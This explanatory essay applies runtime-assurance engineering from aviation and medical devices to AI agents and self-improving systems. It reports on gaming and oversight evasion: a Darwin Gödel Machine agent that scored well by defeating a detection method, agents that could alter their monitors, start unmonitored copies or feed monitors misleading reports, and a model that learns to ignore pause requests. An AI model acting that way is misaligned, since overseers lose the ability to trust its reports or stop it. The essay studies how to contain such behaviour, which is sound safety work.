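This approach began in change management. In the 1990s, many factories and defense systems kept outdated control software because downtime was expensive and a faulty upgrade could be disastrous. Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed the *Simplex architecture* so that operators could put new control software into a working system and the system would survive faults in that software. Sha set out the general argument in a 2001 paper. Crenshaw (2008), whose doctoral committee Sha chaired, describes the architecture as combining two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other.

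Sha has illustrated the principle with sorting. Suppose a program relies on a fast new sorting routine that may contain bugs. A simple checker tests whether each result is in order and contains the original items. If either test fails, the system sorts the list again with a slow method that engineers have proved correct. The final list is right whatever the new routine does. According to seminar slides on the 2001 paper *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, the paper claims that reliability depends less on having many different components than on having one simple, dependable core.

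A drone's monitor has to intervene before anything goes wrong, because rerunning the software can't undo a crash. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two sets of states. The larger set contains every state in which the system is currently within its safety limits. The smaller one, the *safe set*, contains only the states from which a backup controller can keep the system within those limits from then on. A car heading for a wall two feet away at 100 miles per hour hasn't hit anything yet, but it is outside the safe set.

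The system then needs an untrusted primary controller, a monitor, a verified backup controller and a switch. At each check, the monitor predicts where the primary controller's command could take the system by the next check:

- if every state it could reach is in the safe set, the command goes through;
- otherwise, the backup takes over.

This works because a system that starts in the safe set stays in it. If the monitor lets a command through, the system will still be in the set at the next check. If the backup takes over, the system also stays in the set, because engineers defined the set so that it would. The same holds at every later check.

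The argument doesn't depend on how the primary controller works, so, as Hobbs and colleagues point out, engineers can change that controller without verifying the safety mechanism again. Unlike a test result or a proof about one neural network, this guarantee still holds after any number of updates, including those the controller makes to itself. It covers only the dangers that the engineers wrote into the safe set, and it holds only if they predicted the machine's motion correctly.

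### How early a drone has to brake

Suppose a drone must not cross a boundary. Its top speed is *v* = 20 meters per second, and its backup controller can brake at *a* = 5 m/s². From top speed, stopping takes

v²/2a = 400/10 = 40 meters

The monitor checks every half second, and in that time the drone can travel another 10 meters. If the monitor waited for the 40-meter line, it might find the drone at 41 meters, do nothing, and next see it at 31 meters, too late to stop. It therefore has to switch at

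d = v²/2a + vT = 40 + 10 = 50 meters

where *T* is the time between checks. Small changes in the assumptions move this line a long way.

| Situation | Travel before the next check | Stopping distance | Switch at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 10 m | 40 m | 50 m |
| Check every 0.1 seconds | 2 m | 40 m | 42 m |
| Top speed of 10 m/s | 5 m | 10 m | 15 m |
| Braking reduced to 4 m/s² | 10 m | 50 m | 60 m |
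| Top speed of 25 m/s | 12.5 m | 62.5 m | 75 m |
| Drone at 20 m/s that can still accelerate at 5 m/s² | 10.6 m | 50.6 m | 61.3 m |

The last two rows show that engineers can't change the primary controller entirely freely. If they fix the line at 50 meters and a later update raises the top speed to 25, the drone could overshoot the boundary by up to 25 meters. A monitor that measures the speed and allows for acceleration avoids this. Otherwise, an independent part of the drone has to enforce the speed limit, and an update to that part needs the same review as an update to the monitor.

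For more complicated machines, engineers often can't write the safe set as a formula. The monitor can instead simulate the backup's maneuver at every check and confirm that it ends somewhere safe. An airplane can't hover like a drone with rotors, so its maneuver might end in a circle that it can fly repeatedly without hitting anything. Hobbs and colleagues warn that such predictions can become less accurate the further ahead they reach.

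### The aviation standard for run-time assurance

The standards organization ASTM International turned this approach into a standard for unmanned aircraft, F3269, in 2017. The current edition, ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), adds an *input manager* to the Simplex parts. It checks sensor data before the monitor and backup use them, because the monitor can't protect anyone if it relies on a faulty altimeter.

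The standard uses two limits. Crossing the outer one means the system has failed, and crossing the inner one makes the monitor switch to the backup. For the drone, the outer limit is the boundary and the inner limit is the line 50 meters from it. The designer has to account for every delay from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery. They should also keep false alarms acceptably rare and prevent rapid switching between the two controllers.

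Protection exists only where both the monitor and the backup work:

coverage = (conditions some monitor handles) ∩ (conditions some backup handles)

If the drone's monitor needs daylight and its backup can handle only light winds, together they protect the drone only in daylight and light winds. The operator must not fly it at night without adding a monitor that works in the dark, or in a gale without adding a backup that can handle strong winds.

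Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues explain in *ASTM F3269* that the monitor and backup must meet the level of assurance that the untrusted component would otherwise have needed. If that component's failure could destroy the aircraft, the monitor and backup need the highest level. Run-time assurance therefore keeps the same standard of evidence but moves the work from a large component that changes often to a few small ones that rarely change. ASTM says the 2021 edition of the standard allows upgrades to the untrusted component after certification, to minimize later modifications to the approval.

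One example in the standard is an autopilot that keeps learning in flight. If it attempts an unsafe maneuver, the monitor switches to a conventional backup, and the pilot can take over from either. EASA's concept paper largely excludes models that learn in operation, so this would be another way to approve one. Another example, from a German research project, is a cargo drone with a simpler backup. If the drone leaves its permitted area, the system ends the flight before the drone can reach a populated area. These examples show how designers could apply the standard, but they don't show that authorities have certified such aircraft.

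The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System has a track record in service, although the untrusted controller it overrides is a human pilot. In May 2016, a student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and his aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The system rolled the wings level, pulled up, and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

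The designers of an aircraft collision avoidance system ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions. This ranking makes sense because pilots can switch the system off, and one told researchers that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to do so. The designers therefore tested when pilots themselves felt they had to pull up, and set the system to act later than an alert pilot would, with less than 1.5 seconds to spare. People might likewise switch off a monitor for an AI agent if it blocks too much useful work.

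A monitor can also become less effective if the primary controller learns to rely on it. If the monitor fails once in every 10,000 times it is needed, and the controller needs it once a year, a failure would occur about every 10,000 years. If the controller learns to save time by flying at full speed until the monitor brakes, and does this ten times a day, a failure would occur about every 2.7 years. ASTM tells designers not to use run-time assurance as a substitute for a well-designed primary controller. Counting the monitor's interventions after each update would reveal the change, and a sharp rise would be a good reason to roll the update back.

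### Adaptive control on the X-15 and F-15

Self-adjusting flight controllers are older than any of these standards. One of NASA's three X-15 rocket planes carried one, the MH-96, because the plane flew both in dense air and at the edge of space. A control-surface movement large enough to correct a small error in thin air would be far too strong in dense air. The MH-96 adjusted its *gain*, which sets how strongly a controller responds to an error, to stay close to the highest value that the aircraft could tolerate without oscillating.

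The controller improved the aircraft's handling, especially on re-entry, and was highly reliable over its test program. But pilots generally didn't notice when an electronic component failed, partly because the controller compensated by changing its gain.

On November 15, 1967, Major Michael Adams lost control of this aircraft at about 230,000 feet and nearly five times the speed of sound. The aircraft had developed electrical and instrument problems, and its nose had drifted away from the direction of flight. Adams reported a spin at 10:34:01. The aircraft came out of it by 10:34:30, upside down in a steep dive. Seven seconds later, the MH-96 began to drive the control surfaces back and forth at their maximum rate of 26 degrees per second. Surfaces moving at their maximum rate lag behind the controller's commands, so a correction can arrive too late and make the oscillation worse. The aircraft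 began to break up at 10:34:54, and Adams was killed.

Accounts differ on how much the controller contributed to the crash. Edwards Air Force Base's *X-15 in flight*, a photo caption, quotes a NASA report that attributes the crash to a "stable, albeit non-robust adaptive controller". The accident board's recommendations focused on people and displays, calling for a heading indicator in the control room and medical screening of future X-15 pilots for vertigo, according to Popular Science's *In a Fight Between a Pilot and his Aircraft*. Both accounts fit the sequence of events. The oscillation came after the spin, so it can't have caused the spin, but it probably removed Adams's last chance to pull out of the dive.

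*A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident*, a later NASA review, calls this the only aerospace flight accident in which a crew died on a vehicle with adaptive flight control. One accident can't establish a failure rate, but it shows what a monitor would have needed to do. Control surfaces moving at their limit are easy to detect. Recovery would have been harder, because a backup would have had to pull the aircraft out of a hypersonic dive in the remaining 17 seconds.

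In the 2000s, NASA tested neural networks that adapted the controls of a modified F-15 in flight, meant to help damaged aircraft stay controllable. The engineers simulated the damage in software, for example by holding one of the two movable tail surfaces still. They also restricted the speeds and altitudes of the tests and limited how abruptly the network could change its commands. If the network stayed at that limit for too long, the aircraft returned to its conventional controls, and the pilot could switch back at any time.

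NASA's John Bosworth and Peggy Williams-Hayes reported in 2007 that with the tail surface held still, adaptation generally improved the aircraft's response in pitch. But it also made the aircraft tend to oscillate in roll, with the pilot's corrections and the aircraft's responses out of phase. In another test, in which the software made the aircraft less stable, adaptation improved the stability margins, but the network kept changing as long as the pilot kept maneuvering.

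The safeguards let NASA learn this without losing an aircraft. But switching off the experiment also ended the simulated damage, so the conventional controls had an intact aircraft to fly. In a real emergency with a stuck tail surface, those controls might not be a safe backup.

### Rules for human control of AI

AI standards mostly rely on a person to do what the monitor and backup do in an aircraft. They differ in what they require of the system, and none fully covers systems that modify themselves.

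ISO/IEC TS 8200, a voluntary specification from 2024, covers *controllability*, the ability of a person or another outside agent to intervene in how an AI system works. It addresses whether an operator can observe the system's state, how control passes from one party to another, the time and other resources this takes, and how to deal with uncertainty during the transfer. If an agent takes five actions a second and its supervisor needs 30 seconds to understand the situation, the agent takes 150 more actions before the supervisor is ready to take control, so it should pause before handing over control. The specification's scope includes changes of state but doesn't specifically mention changes that a system makes to its own code or weights.

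Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it malfunctions, and disregard or reverse its output. They must also be able to bring it to a halt in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure. The article applies to whatever version is running, so a system that disabled its own stop button would no longer comply. But the article doesn't separately require providers to prevent the system from altering the button.

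Article 15 covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve robustness. A Simplex design would fit that description but isn't required. The article's rule on feedback loops is the only provision here specifically about systems that keep learning. This narrow rule would cover the hospital alarm's faulty feedback, but an agent that loosens its own permissions is a different problem. The cybersecurity rule doesn't clearly cover that problem either, because it is about unauthorized third parties who try to alter the system.

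Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, published in September 2026, covers how the company's own models should behave. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), it ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. A model must accept shutdown and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. This seems to rule out an edit that removes a restriction. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

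| Document | What it requires | Who or what intervenes | Changes the system makes to itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASTM F3269 | Verified monitor and backup around an untrusted component | Software, sometimes with a pilot | Covered, if the monitor, backup and their assumptions stay fixed |
| ISO/IEC TS 8200 | Observable state and workable transfer of control | A person or another system | Not singled out |
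| AI Act, Article 14 | Effective oversight and a way to stop safely | A person | Covered only indirectly |
| AI Act, Article 15 | Robustness, and limits on harmful feedback loops | The provider, through design | Feedback from continued learning |
| Microsoft's draft code | Acceptance of shutdown; no working around rules | The model itself, obeying people | Apparently covered if they get around a rule |

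A human overseer is useful when harm develops slowly. A person who needs two seconds to react would have to stop the drone at least 80 meters from its boundary, and someone who needs ten seconds, as Boeing's test pilot did in the MCAS simulation, would have to act at 240 meters. But a person can recognize a danger that no monitor was programmed to detect.

The Microsoft code has a different weakness when applied to a self-modifying system. A model that has learned to accept shutdown holds that tendency in its weights, and further training could accidentally weaken it. For example, if a model trains on records of its most productive tasks, and it was more productive when it ignored requests to pause, it may come to ignore them more often. The code could make a dangerous action less likely, but a limit outside the model is needed to contain the action if it happens anyway.

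### What general-purpose agents lack

A Simplex design needs a danger that the monitor can measure, a safe state that the backup can reach, and a monitor that the changing system can't alter. The drone has all of these. The hospital alarm comes close for some dangers. Suppose blood oxygen below 80 percent is dangerous, it falls by at most 2 points a minute, nurses need 3 minutes to respond, and a simple backup rule checks every 30 seconds. The rule then has to sound the alarm at

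80 + 2 × 3 + 2 × 0.5 = 87 percent

however often the AI model retrains itself. The rule would miss a patient who deteriorates while oxygen stays normal, so the AI model's own accuracy still matters.

For an agent built on a language model, even the first requirement is hard to meet. An email that reveals a supplier's confidential prices can have the same length, recipient and format as a routine one. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) argues that designers can't list every way such an agent might fail. It adds that some established methods of limiting learning systems need a model of how actions lead to danger, which an agent's surroundings don't provide. It cites a benchmark of 16 popular agents, none of which scored above 60 percent for safety. The agents scored lower on safe behavior (30.4 percent)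 than on safe content (68.4 percent).

One proposal is to check an agent at three stages. Before the agent acts, the first layer checks whether its plan fits the user's intentions and the rules. The second checks whether current conditions allow it to act, and the third checks its physical movements as they happen. A care robot's plan to visit three rooms might pass the first check and fail the second because a medical procedure has begun in one of the rooms. The argument for several layers is convincing, since no check made in advance could have accounted for the procedure.

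The guarantees are probabilities, however. If each layer works 99 percent of the time, all three work at least

1 − 3 × 0.01 = 97 percent

of the time, which still allows up to 30 failures in 1,000 tasks. These percentages also depend on how the agent behaves. The drone's guarantee holds for any primary controller, but a layer that catches 99 percent of today's bad plans may catch fewer after the agent has changed the way it plans. Bensalem and colleagues list keeping such guarantees valid as conditions drift among the open problems.

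The second requirement, a known safe state, is also hard to meet. An agent that stops halfway through moving customer records may leave some in the old database and some in the new one. *Soteria* (2026) points out that existing monitors can block an agent's action but offer no verified plan for what to do next. Its system has the agent write a plan and checks that plan against the rules before the agent uses any tool. If a monitor later blocks a step, the agent looks for an alternative in the plan, which is closer to a verified backup than a simple refusal is. But if the system can't verify a whole plan, it goes ahead with the best partly verified one, and the guarantee no longer covers the whole plan. Companies can also make stopping safer by changing the order of the work. For example, an agent that copies all the records and checks them before deleting any can stop safely at almost any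 point.

The third requirement depends on what the agent can reach. A drone's flight controller sends commands to motors and cannot rewrite the monitor. A general-purpose agent may be able to run any program and use an administrator's password, which could let it change the monitor's settings or start a copy of itself on an unmonitored computer. (Protecting the approval procedure raises the same problem.) The monitor therefore needs its own computer and passwords. It also needs its own source of information, for the same reason that ASTM's standard calls for checks on incoming data. For example, an agent can more easily mislead a monitor that relies on the agent's own spending reports than one that uses bank records.

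Researchers have begun to apply the separation without claiming the full guarantee. In *ADMITBench* (2026), a language model advises on running industrial equipment, and an independent evaluator decides whether each proposed action is admissible and records the first check it failed. The paper describes this as a way to test models, not a certified safety system. According to *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026), how to adapt such safety concepts to agents is an open question, because agents fail through faulty reasoning and ignored instructions rather than broken hardware.

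### Narrow limits that remain possible

Some dangers are still easy to measure, even for an agent that can do almost anything else. Money is the clearest example, and the calculation resembles the drone's. Suppose an agent may spend $10,000 a month, each payment is at most $200, and it can make five payments a minute. If the monitor checks the account once a minute, it has to block further payments once spending reaches

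10,000 − 5 × 200 = $9,000

A bank that checks every payment before releasing it needs no such margin, because nothing can happen between checks.

Several agents can together exceed a limit that each one respects individually. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (2026) gives the example of two agents that share a $100,000 budget. Each sees enough money for its own purchase, but both buy at the same time and overspend. The remedy is to send all purchases through one component that tracks the whole budget and approves them one at a time.

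A monitor can also check consequences beyond the next payment. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) extends run-time assurance from avoiding collisions to checking whether a vehicle can still finish its mission after a given command, including whether enough of its budget remains. Similarly, a purchasing agent's monitor could block an order that is within the limit but leaves too little to pay for deliveries already on the way.

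Similar limits can apply to which folders an agent reads, which addresses it writes to, how many messages it sends in an hour, and how long it runs. Expiring access is especially useful for stopping an agent. If its passwords work for only ten minutes unless an outside program renews them, stopping the renewals cuts off the agent and any copies or scheduled scripts that depend on those passwords, even if nobody knows where they are. It can't stop a script that needs no password.

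Like the drone's boundary, these limits don't depend on how the agent works, so developers don't have to retest them each time it rewrites a skill. An agent that can spend $1,000 a day and do nothing else outside its folder can lose at most $1,000 a day, however badly it changes, though it might waste all of it. The limit also has to apply to the agent's whole lineage. If an agent could start 200 copies of itself, each with its own allowance, the copies could lose $200,000 a day.

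## When the system can change the procedure that approves its changes

A bank that checks each payment can hold an agent to its budget because the agent can't edit the bank's records. The other safeguards also depend on things the system can't alter. Rollback requires an archive that nobody has tampered with, a non-inferiority test requires correct reference answers, and a drone's monitor requires a boundary that the flight controller can't move. A self-referential system may be able to change the archive, the answers or the boundary, and then one mistake can weaken every later check.

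Suppose a test lets through 5 percent of bad changes, and an updater proposes 20 bad changes in a year. On average, one gets through. If the first one to get through also loosens the test, so that half of the remaining bad changes pass, the average rises to about four.

### What existing rules ask of the approval procedure

Medical-device makers already face a small version of this problem, because a change plan is itself a procedure for approving changes. According to the FDA, changing any of the plan's three parts generally requires a new submission, so a manufacturer can't loosen a pass mark by treating it as a technical detail. The agency's authorization letter also cites the plan's title and version number, so the approval procedure has its own baseline.

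Other rules require reviewers to be independent. DO-178C requires someone other than the author to check the most critical work, and IEC 61508 requires more independence at higher safety levels. An independent person may assess a safety function at the lowest of its four levels, but the highest level requires an independent organization. These rules work because different people tend to notice different mistakes. Two copies of one AI model, one proposing changes and the other approving them, would tend to miss the same ones.

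### Qualifying the tools

Aviation also has rules for software that helps to build or test other software. RTCA published DO-330, its standard for qualifying such tools, alongside DO-178C in 2011. *Qualification* means showing that a tool is dependable enough for its job. Developers must qualify a tool when it replaces, reduces or automates a step that DO-178C requires and nobody verifies its output. There are five qualification levels, of which level 1 is the strictest. The required level depends on what the tool's errors could do and on the level of the aircraft software.

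| What the tool could do | Software Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add an error to the aircraft software | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Miss an error, when developers also rely on the tool to skip other work | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Miss an error | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

By analogy, the self-retraining alarm's updater belongs in the first row, because the weights it produces go straight into the product. The evaluator belongs in one of the other rows, because it can overlook a fault but doesn't create one. DO-330 sets less demanding requirements for such tools, which is reasonable when other checks remain. But the evaluator is the last check before installation, so the alarm's manufacturer should hold it to the same standard as the updater.

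When developers change a qualified tool, they have to analyze the effects and produce new evidence for everything the change affects. A compiler maker might do this once a year. An updater that rewrites itself every week would need requalifying every week, and each version would write the next.

Ken Thompson, a co-creator of Unix, showed in 1984 how a fault can survive in such a chain. He described a compiler with two hidden alterations. One added a backdoor whenever the compiler processed the login program, and the other added both alterations whenever it processed its own source code. Thompson could then remove both alterations from the source code, and each new compiler built with the altered one would still contain them, so a reviewer who read all of the source code would find nothing wrong.

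David A. Wheeler later developed a check for this. An engineer compiles the suspect compiler's source with an unrelated compiler, uses the result to compile the same source again, and compares the output with the suspect compiler. If the two differ, something other than the source has influenced one of them. Such an exact comparison doesn't work for learned updaters, because two sound training runs seldom produce identical weights. Developers could still run a second, independently built updater from the same baseline and compare how the results behave, but they would have to decide how much difference is normal.

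### Requiring a proof: the Gödel machine

Qualification relies on people outside the system. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, proposed a design that needs nobody outside, because the program may rewrite any part of itself once it has proved that the rewrite is useful. It works as follows:

1. The program starts with an ordinary method for its task, a *proof searcher*, and axioms that describe its hardware, its own code, its surroundings and a formula for utility, *u*.
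2. The searcher generates possible rewrites together with attempted proofs.
3. It looks for a proof that u(switch now) > u(keep searching).
4. When it finds one, the program carries out the rewrite, which may replace the proof searcher too.

The option to keep searching includes every rewrite the searcher might find later, so a proof shows that making the present rewrite is better than waiting for another. Schmidhuber calls such a change globally optimal, provided the axioms are consistent. In a variant, the program only has to prove that switching is at least as good as continuing to search. This resembles a non-inferiority test with a margin of zero, which prevents small losses from adding up.

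The program may replace the procedure that approves its changes, but the current one must first prove that the replacement is better by the current standard. If the self-rewriting alarm worked this way and its utility formula counted every patient, it could not drop dialysis patients from its test just to raise its score.

A Gödel machine has to ignore any improvement whose value it can't prove. Schmidhuber accepts this, arguing that humans can't do much without a proof either. That seems too pessimistic, since engineers often improve software by testing changes they couldn't prove useful. Writing the axioms and the formula that defines value is a bigger problem. If the axioms assume that sensors never come loose, the machine can use a valid proof to approve an alarm that fails when one does. AI has made formal proofs much easier to produce, but nobody has a complete formula for what makes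 an alarm good for patients.

### The Löbian obstacle

There is also a logical difficulty, which cheaper proofs don't remove. Suppose program A is considering a successor, B. Both use the same proof system, T, and B will act only after proving in T that its action is safe. A can't list everything B will do, so it tries a general argument:

1. If B takes an action, then T proves that the action is safe.
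2. If T proves that an action is safe, then it is safe.
3. Therefore every action that B takes is safe.

A reasons in T, so T has to prove step 2, which is a claim about T itself. The step looks harmless because A already relies on T for its own actions, but it has the form □P → P, where □P means "T proves P" and P is "this action is safe".

In 1955 the logician Martin Löb proved that a system like T can prove □P → P only if it can already prove P. So if T could prove step 2 for every action, it could also prove that every action is safe, including switching off all the alarms on a ward.

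Löb's proof uses a sentence L that is equivalent, within T, to □L → P. In other words, L means "if T proves L, then P". Gödel's methods make it possible to construct such a sentence. The argument then runs:

1. If T proves L, it proves □L → P. It also proves □L, because T can verify its own proofs. Together these give a proof of P. T can carry out this reasoning itself, so it proves □L → □P.
2. Assume that T proves □P → P. Combining this with the previous step, T proves □L → P.
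3. That is equivalent to L, so T proves L.
4. T therefore proves □L, and with □L → P it proves P.

In 2013, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described what this means for self-modifying AI and named the problem the *Löbian obstacle*. It blocks the general argument but not more direct ones, so A can still prove from B's code that B never writes to the test set. The obstacle matters when B is to make open-ended decisions based on its own proofs. A Gödel machine would face it in far-reaching rewrites because, as Schmidhuber points out, proving a rewrite useful also means proving it good for all the later rewrites it affects.

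One way around the obstacle is to use a series of proof systems. T₁ contains T₀ and an axiom that whatever T₀ proves is true, T₂ does the same for T₁, and so on. A program that uses T₁₀ can accept a successor that uses T₉, but after ten generations there is no lower system left. In some attempts to avoid this descent, a program that must eventually press a button can prove that its successor will press it, so it doesn't press the button itself. Each successor does the same, and the button is never pressed.

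Another approach uses probability. In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues described the *logical inductor*, a procedure that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them over time. Its current estimates come to agree with its forecasts of its later ones, which is a form of the confidence in a successor that A needs. But the guarantees hold only in the long run, and the procedure is far too slow for practical use.

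The simplest solution is to keep the proof checker outside the part that the system can change. Developers take responsibility for judging once that T is sound, so the system never has to prove it. The checker then accepts any rewrite that comes with a proof of a stated property. The system can't adopt a stronger proof system by itself, and a bug in the checker remains until someone outside fixes it. These seem like minor drawbacks for a medical device or an aircraft.

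### Requiring a test: the Darwin Gödel Machine

Because they consider it impossible in practice to prove that most changes are beneficial, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced proofs with test scores. Their system starts with one coding agent, built on a language model whose weights stay fixed, and repeats a cycle:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of agents.
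2. A language model reads the parent's test logs and suggests an improvement.
3. The parent makes that improvement to its own code, creating a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts 10 coding tasks, and more if it does well.
5. If it can still edit code, it joins the archive.

*Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (2026), an analysis of the system's logs, gives the rule for picking parents. An agent that solves a share *s* of its tasks and already has *c* children gets the weight

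σ(10(s − 0.5)) / (1 + c)

where σ is the logistic function, which converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. An agent that solves half its tasks and has four children gets a weight of 0.10, while one that solves 30 percent and has none gets 0.12. The system can therefore return to a weaker agent whose changes might lead somewhere better.

After 80 rounds over about two weeks, the share of software repair problems solved on the SWE-bench test had risen from 20 to 50 percent. When the original agent made all the edits instead, progress soon leveled off. The underlying models date from 2024, so the scores matter less now than the comparison.

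On a second benchmark, Polyglot, the share of tasks solved rose from 14.0 to 38.0 percent on the 50 tasks used during the search, but only from 14.2 to 30.7 percent on the full benchmark. The starting agent did about equally well on both, so the difference probably isn't due to the 50 tasks being easier. With so few tasks, it could be due to chance, but keeping the highest scorers also tends to overstate their ability. On this benchmark, the model that suggested improvements could also see the results of tests hidden from the agent while it worked. The only safeguard against suggestions specific to one task was an instruction to avoid them.

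The agents could not edit the benchmark, the archive or the rule for picking parents, but one still gamed an evaluation. In a preliminary experiment on false claims by language models, Zhang and colleagues found that an agent scored well by defeating the detection method without fixing the underlying problem. File permissions on the evaluator would not have prevented this, because an agent can change the evidence the evaluator reads without changing the evaluator itself. Like the software that guards a spending limit, the evaluator needs its own source of information. The evaluator for the self-rewriting alarm, for example, needs blood oxygen readings straight from the bedside monitor, not from a log that the alarm writes.

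An evaluation can go wrong in this way without any attempt to game it. Luo and colleagues point out that an automated check of a robot's grasp can pass a faulty grasp if it doesn't sense the fault. Training may then reinforce that grasp, and the robot will repeat it on real objects.

Zhang and colleagues reported no evidence of harmful or malicious behavior in the agents. They also warned that if a benchmark leaves out safety, the cycle could amplify unwanted behavior over many generations. One of their suggestions is to include an unmodifiable part of the system that can evaluate and halt the rest.

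Some self-improving agents are designed on the assumption that getting better at coding also makes them better at improving themselves. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues found a mismatch between an agent's coding score and its potential for further self-improvement. The mismatch matters for approval as well as efficiency, because testing what a new version can do now may reveal little about the versions it will produce.

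### Making the updater editable: *Hyperagents*

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people wrote the procedure that suggests improvements, and the system couldn't change it. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) removed that restriction by combining the part that does the task and the part that proposes changes into one program, all of which the system can edit. The system still couldn't change the evaluation or, in the main experiments, the rule for picking parents.

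The table shows median scores on tasks that the researchers had held back from the search. Each method ran five times.

| Task | Starting agent | After 100 rounds, editable updater | After 100 rounds, fixed updater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting whether a conference accepted a paper | 0.0 | 0.710 | 0.0 |
| Designing rewards to train a simulated robot | 0.060 | 0.372 | 0.213 |

The starting agent's score of zero is misleading because the agent failed to give its answers in the required format. Part of the gain came from learning the format.

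Another experiment bears more directly on approval. The researchers gave agents developed on these two tasks a new one, grading solutions to difficult mathematics problems. At first the agents scored 0.0, the same as the original agent. The researchers then froze each updater and let it produce new versions for 50 rounds. With the original updater, the median score was still 0.0, while with the transferred ones it reached 0.630. Transferring only the updater gave 0.620, but transferring only the part that does the task gave 0.100.

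A release test on mathematics grading would have found no difference between the original agent and the transferred one, even though they would develop differently over the next 50 rounds. To approve a new updater, reviewers therefore need to run it for a while in isolation and test its descendants for safety as well as skill. Testing after every round would catch a sudden problem, but only a longer run would show what the updater's changes lead to over time.

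The agents also built tools to track their own performance and kept notes on which earlier versions had done best. One agent noted that a recent version accepted 94 percent of papers and needed correcting. This is sensible engineering, and it means the agents now did some of the judging themselves, even though the official evaluation stayed fixed. A mistaken note could influence many later proposals without changing the official test.

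*Hyperagents* also includes preliminary work on letting the system improve the rule for picking parents. The researchers suggest letting it modify the evaluation too in future, but acknowledge that keeping these parts fixed helps with safety. They ran the agents in restricted environments without general internet access and hid the final test tasks. They note that hiding those tasks prevents the agents from learning the answers but doesn't stop them from gaming the scores used during the search.

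### Soni's release gates

A more cautious design lets a system change its own rules in only one direction. *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (Soni, 2026) describes Antahkarana, software for running AI agents. A component called the control ring checks each action the agent proposes and issues a single-use token for each one it allows. Tools that affect the outside world run only with a matching token.

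The improver, which proposes new rules, has to use a format that can express only policy rules, such as a threshold or a blocked category of action.

| Proposed change | What happens |
|---|---|
| A stricter rule that passes the tests | It can take effect automatically |
| A looser rule | A person has to approve it |
| A rule whose measured effect differs from the predicted one | The system rejects it |
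| A change to the tests or the verifier | The format has no way to express it |

A fixed calculation decides whether a change makes a rule stricter or looser, so the improver can't get a change through by mislabeling it. In a demonstration, the system responded to near misses by lowering its risk-score threshold for notifying someone from 0.80 to 0.59. This made the rule stricter, so the change took effect without a person's approval.

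Soni tested the design in several ways.

| Test | Result | Scope |
|---|---|---|
| Search of every reachable state for an action without a token | None in 291 states | A small model of the control logic |
| Deliberately broken versions of that model | The checker caught all three, in 4, 5 and 8 steps | The same model |
| Attacks using malicious instructions | The system blocked all 432 | One set of attacks, with a 7-billion-parameter model |
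| Search for violations of five rules for accepting improvements | None in 72 possible inputs | The logic of the acceptance decision |
| Self-improvement by a small language model | Accuracy rose from 20 to 70 percent; the system rejected two bad candidates | One run on real hardware |

The deliberately broken models are a good idea that manufacturers could borrow, because a checker that has never rejected anything might be unable to reject a bad update. The alarm's manufacturer could occasionally submit a bad update on purpose, such as one that drops dialysis patients from the test, and check that the procedure stops it.

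The other results are narrow in scope. The search of 291 states covers the whole model, but the model leaves out the learned component that scores each action's risk. If that component gives a dangerous action a low score, the control ring can issue a valid token for it. Checking the 72 inputs shows that the acceptance rules give the right answer when their inputs are true, but it can't show that a reported gain in accuracy is real. Blocking all 432 attacks is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 0.7 percent on attacks of the same kind, and a determined attacker would look for other kinds.

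Soni also ran all the tests of his system himself, and he calls this the fundamental limitation. He plans to let outsiders attack the system, and to publish results from a long deployment, measured against limits set in advance. He had completed neither when he wrote the paper.

Automatic tightening isn't always safe. If the hospital alarm responds to each missed patient by sounding at a lower score, nurses will hear more false alarms and may start to ignore them. Five reductions proportional to the one in the demonstration would take a threshold from 0.80 to below 0.18. An attacker could also deliberately cause near misses until the system blocked legitimate work. The rule suits an agent whose safest action is to do nothing. Where inaction can also harm people, the system needs limits in both directions and human approval to go beyond either one.

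A later version of Antahkarana can also adopt improvements to its own abilities, which are hard to classify as "stricter" or "looser". The acceptance rules require a strict, verified gain and a successful test against attacks, and they make each change reversible in one step. But a more skilled agent may find a way to do harm that the unchanged policy allows.

### Separating the proposer from the approver

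Gong and colleagues want to prevent a change from affecting the authority that approves it. They also distinguish approval from testing. A good test result is evidence for a decision, but it doesn't give the system permission to install the change or expand its own access. They want stricter approval for changes whose effects could spread further.

The hospital alarm could have three levels of approval.

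| What changes | Who approves it |
|---|---|
| Model weights, under the agreed procedure | An automatic test on a separate computer |
| Test data or retraining code, within the plan | The manufacturer's reviewers, with clinicians |
| The plan, including its pass marks | The FDA |

When levels are fixed, nothing on one level can change the level above it. *Hyperagents* (Zhang et al.) objects that this limits how much a system can improve, and that adding levels only moves the limit up, however many are added. This objection is fair if the aim is unlimited improvement. For safety, the levels only have to reach people whom the system can't alter, and a few levels are enough.

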